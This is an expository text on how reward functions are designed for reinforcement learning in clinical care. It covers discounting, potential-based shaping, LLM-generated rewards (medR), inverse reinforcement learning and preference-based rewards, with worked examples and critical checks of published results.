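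With a discount factor of 0.99 per four-hour step, a reward a year away has a weight below one billionth, which is hard to defend as a valuation of next year's survival. Designers avoid this problem by giving the reward before the outcome occurs. In the AI Clinician, the reward for 90-day survival came at the end of a course of at most 72 hours, so the remaining weeks were not discounted. Readers therefore need to know the discount factor, the step length and when the reward is given to work out how much a published system values later health.

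Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, objects that discounting makes Q-values hard to interpret, and replaces the fixed $\gamma$ with the patient's own chance of surviving the next step:

$$Q_S(s,a) = \bigl(1 - h(s,a)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q_S(s',a')\bigr]$$

The hazard $h(s,a)$ is the probability of dying within the step. $Q_S$ is 1 when the patient leaves intensive care and 0 at death, so before then it is the probability of leaving alive. A patient who faces a 2% risk of death in each of three hours and then moves to a ward has a value of 0.98³, or about 0.94. A clinician can check this probability against experience, but can hardly do the same with a discounted total of points.

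Nanayakkara compared this with ordinary terminal rewards of ±1 on 18,472 sepsis patients, of whom 1,828 died, and rescaled both sets of values to run from 0 to 1. In the last 24 hours before a death, the median value under the ordinary reward was still above 0.75. The survival values separated patients who died from those who recovered much better. Part of that advantage is built in, since the method includes a network trained to predict death within the hour. Only 0.07% of the hourly states were deaths, so the training sample included extra deaths, which tends to inflate the predicted risks. The values would need checking against real death rates before being read as probabilities.

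Removing the discount factor is still a judgement about how much the timing of a death matters. In this study, a death in the first hour and a death after a month both count as zero, so postponing a death earns no extra reward. The study also excluded patients who left intensive care alive and then died in hospital.

### The shaping theorem

The usual response to late outcomes is to add rewards along the way, but these can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

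Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that rules this out. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which says how promising the state looks. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a better state earns points, and moving back loses them. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over a course of three steps:

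$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. A sum that cancels in this way is called a telescoping sum. For a course of $N$ steps with original total $G$, the new total is

$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The patient's starting state is the same whatever the policy does, so $\Phi(s_0)$ shifts every total equally and cannot affect which policy is best. The other term depends on the patient's final state, which treatment influences. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that this term shrinks to zero in a process that never ends, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Hospital stays end, so the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero.

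Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that potential-based shaping can change the optimal policy when final states have nonzero potentials. In his example, an episode can end in one of two states, with rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1,000 and 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1 the agent prefers the ending with a reward of 0. Final states also need a potential of zero when an episode ends only because the data do, as when the records stop after 72 hours but the patient is still in the hospital.

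An invented case shows the difference between a potential and a plain bonus. A patient in intensive care has just become stable, and 20 hours remain in the record. Discharge is worth 15 points, and there is no discounting.

| Added reward | Discharge now | Keep for 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 |
| 1 point per stable hour | 15 | 20 |
| Potential of 5 for being stable | 5 + 15 − 5 = 15 | 5 + 0 − 5 = 0 |

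With the hourly bonus, the best policy keeps a patient who could go home. The potential adds 5 points once, when the patient becomes stable, and nothing for staying stable. It subtracts those 5 points when the course ends, so each plan scores what it would with no added reward. If the designer had instead set the potential at 20 and forgotten to reset it when the record ends, keeping the patient would earn 20 points and discharge would still earn 15, so the best policy would again keep the patient.

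An hourly reward can make sense in diabetes, where staying in the healthy range is itself the aim, so it is reasonable for Basu and colleagues to reward every step spent there. It fits intensive care less well, because the aim there is to recover and leave.

Potentials can add knowledge about how to reach the goal. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, which would make learning easy. A doctor's prognosis could serve as a rough estimate of that value. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a shaped learner with an unshaped one whose initial Q-values are the potentials. A wrong prognosis gives a poor first estimate and slows learning, but the best policy stays the same. That guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which a neural network trained on a few thousand patients only approximates.

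Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus for moving between states is certain to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows how patients respond to treatment. Another kind may still happen to preserve it in a particular hospital. The SOFA-lactate reward does not meet the conditions, so whoever chose its weights was also changing the goal.

### Potentials written by language models

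*medR* hands the design of the potential to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. It covers sepsis treatment, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients and dialysis doses for 857. For each task, the model first receives statistics on every measurement, including how often it is missing and how closely it follows deaths and doses. It picks the most informative ones and gives a reason for each. The researchers repeat this several times, keep the measurements that win a vote and check them with clinicians. The model then writes 20 candidate reward functions as computer code, all in this form:

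$$R = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda C(a_t)$$

$$\Phi(s_t, t) = \delta(t)\sum_f \omega_f\, S_f(v_{t,f})\, U_f(\Delta t_{t,f})$$

For each measurement $f$, $S_f$ scores how close the value $v$ is to healthy, $U_f$ shrinks as the reading gets older, and $\omega_f$ is a weight. The factor $\delta(t)$ decreases the potential over the stay, and $C$ is a penalty for treatment.

Three criteria decide between the candidates, each a correlation with the total reward that a candidate gives to patients in the records:

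- *Survival* compares the total with a score that gives 1 point for surviving plus the share of time for which SOFA stays within two points of its value at admission. As printed, the formula also withholds credit when SOFA improves by two points or more.
- *Confidence* asks that patients with out-of-date measurements receive lower totals.
- *Competence* compares the total with how far the patient's measurements moved towards normal, less a charge for the doses used.

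An algorithm discards every candidate that another matches or beats on all three criteria, and picks the one closest to the best achievable scores.

The models' choices are easy to read, so questionable ones are easier to find. In the sample sepsis reward in *medR*, an hour at the top level of both fluids and vasopressors carries a penalty of 0.5, and the potential cannot exceed 1. Two such hours therefore outweigh the largest possible improvement in the patient's condition. A third of the potential measures how recent the readings are, so a new blood test adds to it whatever the result.

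The estimated values of the resulting policies, with 95% intervals, look impressive:

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the clinicians' own treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival or death only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
| Intermediate rewards only | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
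| *medR* with GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

In dialysis the intervals for *medR* and the survival-only reward are almost identical, and in sepsis a reward based on SOFA alone comes close to *medR*. The clearest gain over these older rewards is in ventilation. The paper also reports improvements over clinicians of 77%, 67% and 60%, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. All the figures come from scoring the policies under a reward generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. They measure how well each policy fits the notion of good treatment built into that reward, and clinicians may score low because theirs is different.

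The policies trained with *medR* also matched clinicians' treatment of surviving patients more often than the survival-only policies did. They agreed on the exact treatment 27.7% of the time against 25.4% in sepsis, and 24.2% against 19.8% in ventilation. For dialysis doses, agreement was 66.4% against 50.8%, though that figure varied widely between training runs. However, by the paper's own argument about robust patients, agreement with the care that survivors received is weak evidence of good care.

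The formula contains no reward for survival. The designers use deaths to choose between candidate rewards but leave them out of the reward itself because the outcome is such a noisy signal. This avoids the noise but risks favouring the wrong thing. Data from more patients would reduce the noise in a survival reward but would not correct that error.

*medR* also gives up the protection of the shaping theorem, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the goal of an original reward, but *medR* has no original reward. If the potential were zero at the end, as the theorem requires, every policy would receive the same total from shaping. Policies would then differ only in their treatment penalties, and the best policy would be to treat nobody. The medical goal of *medR* therefore lies entirely in the potential of the final state, which a designer who wanted to preserve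 an existing goal would set to zero.

*medR* argues that its fading potential forces the policy to stabilise patients early. The telescoped total does not bear this out. Writing $h_T$ for the patient's health score at the end of the course, before fading, the total is

$$G = \gamma^T\delta(T)\,h_T - \Phi(s_0, 0) - \lambda\sum_t \gamma^t C(a_t)$$

The formula does not account for when a patient became stable. Two patients who start alike, receive equally costly treatment and end their courses at hour 48 in the same condition earn the same total, even if one was stable by hour 5 and the other only at hour 47. The formula rewards a short course. It does remove the incentive to hold on to a stable patient, because the potential loses value every hour.

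But a course can also end early because the patient dies, and the formula has no term for death. In the sample sepsis reward, the potential halves every 48 hours. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a health score of 0.9 at hour 72 contributes 0.154, while a score of 0.2 at hour 10 contributes 0.157. A patient who dies at hour 10 with a score of 0.2 therefore yields slightly more reward than one who is nearly well at hour 72, even before subtracting the penalties for longer treatment. The records do not show this pattern overall, since in sepsis the total reward had a correlation of 0.68 with the score that combines survival and a steady SOFA. That correlation comes from patients whom clinicians were trying to save, and a policy trained to maximize the reward could behave differently.

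### Rewarding the questions as well as the answer

A final outcome also doesn't always show how a program reached its decision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied this with a small medical language model, MedGemma-4B. The model starts with an incomplete case, asks for findings one at a time and then commits to an action. The three simulated tasks are reviewing a request for more medication, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting a blood thinner. Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, so they could calculate the best possible line of questioning for every case.

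The outcome reward is the value of the chosen action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 per question. The dense version adds credit for each question that reduces uncertainty:

$$R_{\text{train}} = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n}(H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

$U$ is the value of the action, $n$ is the number of questions, and $H_t$ is the entropy after question $t$, a measure of uncertainty about the patient's condition. The training method compares the totals of eight attempts at the same case and reinforces the better ones.

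This sum also telescopes, to $\lambda(H_0 - H_n)$. All eight attempts start from the same uncertainty, so only the penalty for uncertainty left at the moment of decision affects the comparison. If the final potential were set to zero, as the theorem requires, that penalty would vanish and the credit would change nothing in this method. Any effect of the credit therefore came from altering the goal during training. Murphy and Saenz do not claim that the credit preserves the best policy, but they score every trained model under the original reward, so the results show whether training on the altered goal helped achieve the original one.

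It did, modestly, in the pain task. The table gives results on 60 new cases, averaged over three training runs except for the untrained model. "Near-best" is the share of the 35 moderate-risk cases in which at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best possible score.

| Model | Average reward | Near-best, moderate risk | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
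| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| With credit for questions | 0.313 | 0.67 | 2.1 |

The best possible policy asks about 3.9 questions. Outcome-only training raised the average reward partly by teaching the model to ask fewer questions. On high-risk cases, that model's average reward fell from 0.160 to 0.098, while the model given credit for questions stayed at 0.157. However, the test set had only two high-risk cases, so the moderate-risk results are stronger evidence.

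The size of the credit strongly affected how many questions the model asked. In the blood-thinner task, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the credit roughly offset the 0.03 penalty for asking. The model then asked 2.7 questions, close to the ideal 2.8. It asked 1.2 at $\lambda = 0.03$ and 4.1 at $\lambda = 0.2$, where the credit for a useful question exceeded the penalty and the model was rewarded for asking in itself, much as with the stable hours above. Yet $\lambda = 0.1$, which produced the most sensible questioning, scored slightly lower on the original reward (−0.036) than training without any credit (−0.012). Given these scores, anyone who prefers the more careful model is applying a standard that the original reward leaves out.

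In the medication task, the model had first learned from examples of careful questioning. Further training with the outcome reward raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431 and cut its average number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3. On the seven high-risk cases among the 60, however, its average reward fell from 0.195 to 0.032, and giving credit for questions brought it only to 0.043. Such a small group has little influence on an average over all patients. Murphy and Saenz had also set the values in $U$ by hand, and clinical experts had not validated them. If emergencies should count for more, someone has to raise their value in $U$ or their share of the training cases.

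## Rewards learned from clinicians' decisions and judgements

Few clinicians could say how many points a reward function should subtract for an hour on a ventilator. But they weigh such things whenever they choose a treatment, and afterwards they can usually say whether a patient's care went well. Researchers have tried to learn rewards from both these choices and these judgements. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from the treatments clinicians chose, assuming those choices were close to optimal under that reward. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* learns a reward from judgements that one course of treatment was better than another.

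### Inferring a reward from treatment records

In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer lists features that might matter, such as a heart rate in the normal range or an hour on the ventilator. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. The program guesses the weights, computes the best policy for them and compares that policy with what clinicians did. It then changes the weights so that the clinicians' treatment earns more reward than the computed policy, and repeats the process until the two are close.

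In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) applied the idea to 707 ventilated patients in MIMIC-III who had received the sedative propofol. Every ten minutes, the policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four sedation levels to give. They used the seven-part form of the reward that Prasad and colleagues had written by hand, and aimed to learn its weights from the records.

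Yu and colleagues first compared the average total of each feature under the clinicians and under the computed policy, but this method did not converge. They attributed the failure to features linked to the length of stay and the number of times a patient went on and off the ventilator. These depend on the patient's situation, the doctor's habits and the shortage of beds in the unit. If a method treats every decision as evidence of medical priorities, the reward it learns can reflect a bed shortage instead.

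They then used a Bayesian version, which allows for some error. It assumes that clinicians choose better treatments more often than worse ones, with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The Q-values come from the best policy for a candidate reward $R$, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently clinicians pick the best treatment. If raising a dose has a Q-value of 55 and leaving it alone has 49, a clinician raises the dose 65% of the time with $\alpha = 0.1$ and almost always with $\alpha = 1$. The product of these probabilities over all recorded decisions measures how well $R$ fits the records. The program moves through possible weights in small random steps, favouring those that fit better.

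Yu and colleagues then checked how often each policy matched clinicians' choices for 141 other patients:

| Weights | Ventilator | Sedation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from clinicians | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| All equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random, first set | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random, second set | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random, third set | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

The learned weights were 0.26 for keeping vital signs in range, 0.28 for time on the ventilator, and only 0.02 for having to go back on it. Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors put physiological stability and avoiding extra hours of ventilation first. The table gives little support for this, because equal weights explain the decisions almost as well as the learned weights do. For sedation decisions, even the third set of random weights comes about as close.

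The sign of one weight is also unclear. The paper describes the 0.28 as a penalty, but the printed formula adds it to the reward at every step on the ventilator. Coming off the ventilator adds at most 0.18, and each later step off it adds at most 0.12. If the program used the formula as printed, the inferred reward favours keeping patients ventilated, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

### Why many rewards fit the same decisions

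The near-tie between learned and equal weights reflects a general problem, which is that many different rewards can fit the same records. A reward of zero everywhere fits any set of records because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling a reward or adding a potential-based shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged. Assumptions about the form of the reward rule out some of these alternatives, but the designer has to supply those assumptions.

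Even with a simple formula, one decision reveals little about how a clinician weighs burden against survival. Suppose again that plan A gives 80% survival with a burden of 0.7, plan B gives 74% with a burden of 0.2, and a clinician chooses plan A. Her weight on burden, $w$, must be below 0.12, but it could be 0.10 or zero. If she later refuses the same extra burden for a patient who would gain only three percentage points of survival, her $w$ must be above 0.06. More decisions narrow the range only if they involve different trade-offs.

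The calculation also assumes that she knows the true survival rates. If she wrongly believed that both plans gave 80% survival, she would choose plan B even if she cared very little about burden. The program would then infer a $w$ above 0.12 and treat her factual mistake as a value judgement.

The assumption that past practice was near-optimal has a similar problem. The Bayesian formula allows for random errors, but not for a habit shared across a hospital. If clinicians routinely gave too much fluid, the inferred reward would assign value to giving fluid. Tan and colleagues say the assumption often fails because expertise, local protocols and patients vary. It is also hard to reconcile with the AI Clinician's estimate that clinicians fell far short of the best policy for survival. If that shortfall was real, clinicians were either pursuing other goals as well, which inverse reinforcement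 learning might uncover, or making mistakes, which it would build into the reward.

Yu and colleagues labelled a case "expert" if the patient went on the ventilator only once and passed the breathing trial. The learned policy matched 44.5% of sedation doses in these cases, 48.5% where the patient went on once but failed the trial, and 63.4% where the patient went on more than once. So it agreed most with the care they considered flawed. They suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer. The labels may also reflect the patients' condition more than the doctors' skill, since easier cases are more likely to meet the "expert" criteria whoever treats them.

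### Penalizing departures from clinicians' doses

A related method keeps a hand-written reward and adds a penalty for disagreeing with clinicians. Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, trained a policy to maximize

$$J = (1-\varepsilon)\,J_{\text{reward}} - \varepsilon\,J_{\text{difference}}$$

The first term is the expected total reward, and the second measures how far the policy's treatments are from those in the records. Suppose a new dose would add 0.2 to the expected reward and count as a difference of 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the gain is 0.18 and the penalty 0.10, so the policy changes the dose. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the gain is 0.16 and the penalty 0.20, so it keeps the usual dose. Whoever sets $\varepsilon$ decides how large the expected benefit must be for the policy to depart from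 usual practice, and the paper does not report the value it used.

Such a penalty makes sense for safety, because estimates for treatments that clinicians rarely gave are unreliable, and staying near common practice avoids relying on them. But it discourages well-supported improvements on common practice as much as it discourages guesses.

The results show only that the penalty brought the policy's choices closer to clinicians' choices. With the penalty, the policy reached 99% agreement on ventilation after 20 rounds of training instead of 60. For sedation, it chose the clinician's exact level 41.5% of the time with or without the penalty, but the penalty made its misses smaller, reducing the mean squared error from 3.10 to 2.49. The largest gain in exact agreement, from 41% to 47%, was again among patients who went on the ventilator more than once. The paper claims that the method improves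 the therapeutic effect but doesn't estimate what would have happened to patients under the policy.

### From pairs of patient courses to a policy

Comparisons are easier for clinicians to provide. A doctor who could not write a formula or demonstrate perfect treatment may still be able to say which of two patients' courses went better. Learning from such judgements takes four steps.

1. *Collect pairs.* A judge compares two courses of treatment, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and marks the better one.
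2. *Score them.* A reward model, usually a neural network, gives a number to each state and treatment. Adding these up over a course gives its return, $R(\tau)$.
3. *Fit the model.* The program adjusts the reward model until its returns predict the judge's choices.
4. *Train a policy.* Ordinary reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest expected return under the learned reward.

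The third step needs a rule that turns returns into predictions. Most studies use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". If the two courses have returns of 2 and 1, the judge prefers the first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$ = 7.39/10.11, or 73%. Returns of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the returns.

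The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. It is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the judge prefers the first course, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the judge prefers the second. Training reduces the average loss by raising the model's return for the preferred course and lowering its return for the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to each return has a magnitude of 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so judgements that the model gave a low probability change it more.

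A judgement about a whole course of treatment does not identify which individual treatment made it better. Reward models that distribute reward differently over the steps can give the same returns and fit the comparisons equally well, so the credit-assignment problem remains.

The formula also treats disagreement between judges as noise. Suppose three-quarters of clinicians prefer a gentle course and a quarter prefer an aggressive one, all of them certain. The model fits a difference in returns of ln 3, or about 1.1, as it would for a single clinician who was unsure. A policy trained on that reward then chooses the gentle course whenever those are the options, and the fitted difference does not show that a quarter of the clinicians disagreed.

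### Simulated patients and programmed preferences

The first cancer studies of this kind used a simulator that Zhao and colleagues had published in 2009. Each month the program chooses a dose of chemotherapy, which shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and both tumour size and toxicity raise the risk of death. Zhao's hand-written reward included −60 for a death. Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues, in *Construction de récompenses par apprentissage par préférences*, call that number arbitrary and propose replacing it with comparisons, using a rule from Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012):

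- A patient who lives longer has the better course.
- Two patients who die at the same time are not comparable.
- If both survive, one course is better only if its highest toxicity and its final tumour size are both no worse than the other's.

Fürnkranz and colleagues had a computer simulate different doses from the same state and rank them by their results, without a numerical reward. A programmed rule determined the rankings, so no oncologist judged the treatment courses.

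The rule does not specify how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, but the Bradley-Terry reward that Yazzourh and colleagues propose fitting to it has to. Suppose the return for survivors is minus $a$ times toxicity minus $b$ times tumour size. Any positive $a$ and $b$ agree with every comparison the rule makes between survivors, but the policy's choice depends on their ratio whenever a higher dose would shrink the tumour and raise toxicity. That ratio depends on which pairs were in the training data and how the program fitted them, so nobody has chosen it. The paper is a proposal and reports no results.

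Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to reduce the number of comparisons. Their work began with robot swarms, where an expert can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. The program shows the expert one new course at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. To choose the next one, the program looks for the policy with the best expected result, averaged over the expert's two possible answers.

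A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on the simulated cancer task. A busy clinician could provide that many, although ranking simulated patients is easier than comparing real ones with long and incomplete records. The method also describes a course by the share of time it spends in each type of state. This discards the order of events, so a recovery followed by a relapse can look the same as the reverse.

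Xu, Kamra and Liu, in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, later applied neural networks to simulated cancer and sepsis treatment. Two programs treat the same simulated patient, and a programmed treatment goal determines which did better. One goal is based only on survival. Another ranks survival first and, if the patient survives under both programs, favours the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. A reward model learns from these comparisons while both programs learn from the reward model.

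The cancer results, averaged over ten training runs, were as follows. In the last column, lower is better.

| Method | Survival | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| The 2012 method of Fürnkranz and colleagues | 21.8% | 2.21 |
| Hand-written reward, +1 for survival and −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Best weighted sum found by search | 29.0% | 0.66 |
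| Preferences, survival only | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| Preferences, survival then side effects | 31.3% | 0.39 |

The ±1 reward and the survival-only preferences express the same goal. The higher survival must therefore come from easier learning, not from a better account of what matters. Learning may be easier because the reward model gives a signal at every step.

In the sepsis task, the program decided when to give the patient a two-hour blood-cleaning procedure. Survival was slightly higher with the two learned rewards than with the hand-written one, and the program used 7% and 15% fewer procedures with them.

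When the researchers dropped ties, meaning pairs in which both patients survived or both died, only about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs remained. The model then predicted preferences of 75% to 25% between courses that were equally good under the goal. Counting each tie as half a vote for each course fixed this and raised survival above 30%. Real clinicians will often call two courses equally good, so a system that forces them to choose, or discards their ties, may learn distinctions they never made.

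### Preferences taken from discharge summaries

Asking clinicians to compare thousands of real patients would be expensive. Tan and colleagues looked for judgements that clinicians had already written down. Their method, CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards), uses the discharge summaries that doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. The language model GPT-OSS-120B read the summaries of sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and scored each course from 1 to 5:

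| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden or early collapse that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or unavoidable decline |
| 3 | Survival with a very poor outcome, such as new dependence on dialysis, or a move to hospice |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The final dataset had 25,370 intensive care stays, of which 3,877 ended in death. The language model also rated from 0 to 1 how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment, because some summaries were mainly about other illnesses.

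Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, while two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.910 between the model and clinicians and 0.917 between clinicians. This is good evidence that the model applies the scale much as clinicians do. But the clinicians were using the same scale, so their agreement does not show that they would have ranked outcomes this way on their own.

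The program then paired patients with different scores and trained a reward model with a modified Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = \Delta_{ij}\,\eta_i\,\eta_j\,\log\bigl(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R_i - R_j)}\bigr), \qquad m_{ij} = m_0 + \alpha\Delta_{ij}$$

Patient $i$ has the higher score, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the gap between the scores, and $\eta$ is the relevance rating. With a margin $m$ of zero, the logarithm is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The margin raises the target difference in returns when the scores are further apart. A pair scored 5 and 1 counts four times as much as one scored 5 and 4.

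Only the difference between scores matters, so moving from 1 to 2, which separates two kinds of death, counts as much as moving from 2 to 3, which separates death from survival. The scale also ranks a slow death above a sudden one, which some patients would dispute. A patient who accepts hospice care gets at most a 3, however well that choice suited them.

Tan and colleagues compared the learned reward with older ones by correlating each patient's total reward with what happened to them:

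| Reward | Days free of organ support | Death in hospital | Vasopressor dose | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA-lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 0.41 |

Discharge destination is scored from 0 (death or hospice) to 7 (going home). CN-PR is more strongly associated with recovery and treatment intensity than the other rewards are, but less strongly associated with death than the survival-only reward is. The paper therefore wrongly includes mortality among the outcomes with which CN-PR had stronger associations.

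The shortfall is smaller than it may look because these are rank correlations, which cannot reach −1 when the outcome is yes-or-no and patients' totals vary widely. When 15% of patients die, the limit is about −0.62 if no two totals are equal, and slightly stronger if some are. The survival-only reward, which is made from deaths, unsurprisingly correlates with death about as strongly as this measure allows. CN-PR's correlation is not much weaker.

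Tan and colleagues also tested the reward on 4,404 sepsis patients from Amsterdam. The Dutch database lacked some variables, so they trained a version without them on the American data and applied it unchanged in Amsterdam. Its correlation with days free of organ support was 0.74, against 0.68 for a reward based only on survival. Its correlation with death was −0.69, against −0.76 for the survival-only reward. The pattern held in a different country, although nobody scored Dutch discharge summaries to see whether doctors there judge a good course the same way.

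The evidence for the resulting policy is weaker. The researchers measured how far clinicians' doses were from the policy's for each patient and compared that distance with outcomes, adjusting for age and initial severity. In the American data, each standard deviation further from the CN-PR policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival-only policy. The odds of death were 62% higher per standard deviation for CN-PR and 65% higher for the survival-only policy, so the two were about equal on mortality.

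A policy that picked doses at random should have shown no such pattern, but each additional standard deviation of distance from it was associated with shock ending 4.2 hours sooner. The Amsterdam data showed a similar effect. Random doses are moderate on average, so the patients whose doses were furthest from them were probably those who needed little treatment. The distance measure therefore seems to reflect how ill patients were, even after the adjustment. This would favour any policy that recommends low doses, as CN-PR does for milder cases.

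The summaries also limit whose judgement the reward can contain, because they record the clinician's view of what happened, not the patient's. A survivor who found the treatment unbearable and one who would gladly repeat it could both receive a score of 5, unless the doctor mentioned the difference. The doctor also writes the summary after the outcome is known, often about care that the same team provided.

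### One oncologist's plan as the standard

In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) based the reward on the treating oncologist's plan, not on the patient's outcome. They used records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and held out 142 for testing. Their agent, a small language model, starts with a one-line description of the patient and has five turns to request findings from the record and recommend a first treatment.

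A larger language model, GPT-5.2, extracted each oncologist's plan and reasons from the clinical notes. The same model then judged the agent's attempts, giving 0 to 5 points each for the information gathered, the drug regimen and the reasoning:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{info}} + r_{\text{regimen}} + r_{\text{reason}}}{15} - 0.2\,p - 0.4\,c$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the agent made a formatting error and $c$ is 1 if it never gave a recommendation. Training raised the agent's average reward on the test patients from 0.339 to 0.609, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.512 on the same task.

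Chen and colleagues also asked four oncologists to work through 34 of the test cases using the same interface:

| | Total reward | Information | Regimen | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 0.573 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.68 |
| Trained agent | 0.600 | 2.93 | 3.38 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.544 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

The oncologists' 2.91 out of 5 for the regimen more likely reflects differences between competent oncologists than frequent bad choices, since the score seems to measure how closely they resemble one colleague. The interface may also have hindered them. The agent had practised on 665 other patients from the same hospital, so its higher score shows that it had learned to predict that hospital's choices well. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as suggestive because it covers only 34 cases.

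They recognise that several plans may be defensible for one patient, and they chose real decisions over guidelines because doctors often have good reasons to depart from guidelines. Their scoring instructions still favour the plan in the record. An exact match with good reasons earns 5 points for the regimen, while an equivalent regimen should lose a little unless the agent justifies it from clinical findings. The example given is FOLFOX and CAPOX, two combinations that share the same main drug, oxaliplatin. The main practical difference is that the second drug is given by infusion in FOLFOX and as tablets in CAPOX, which can matter a good deal to a patient.

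Losing one point lowers the total reward by only 0.067, but the training method magnifies the loss. The agent attempts each case eight times, and the method subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score, then divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the oncologist chose FOLFOX, four attempts recommend it and score 5, and four recommend CAPOX and score 4, with everything else equal. The normalized scores are about +1 for FOLFOX and −1 for CAPOX, and they would be the same if CAPOX had scored zero. A deduction meant to be small can therefore teach the agent to avoid an equally good plan.

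Reasonable plans that are not equivalent to the oncologist's choice score lower. A gentler regimen for a frail patient scores 2 if it belongs to the same treatment class as that choice, and 1 if it does not. The dataset includes only patients who went on to have chemotherapy, so an agent that recommended no chemotherapy could never match the record. The patient record template also has no field for what the patient wanted. If an oncologist chose tablets because the patient asked for them, the agent is rewarded for guessing tablets without seeing the reason.

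Chen and colleagues suggest that records from many doctors mix different treatment styles, such as different ways of balancing the intensity of treatment against its toxicity. More records would then add more styles, and an agent trained to match them all would learn the most common style for each type of patient. A fairer reward would give full marks to every plan that a panel of oncologists considered acceptable for the patient. The panel would have to judge the alternatives before training, and would still have to decide how much disagreement to accept.

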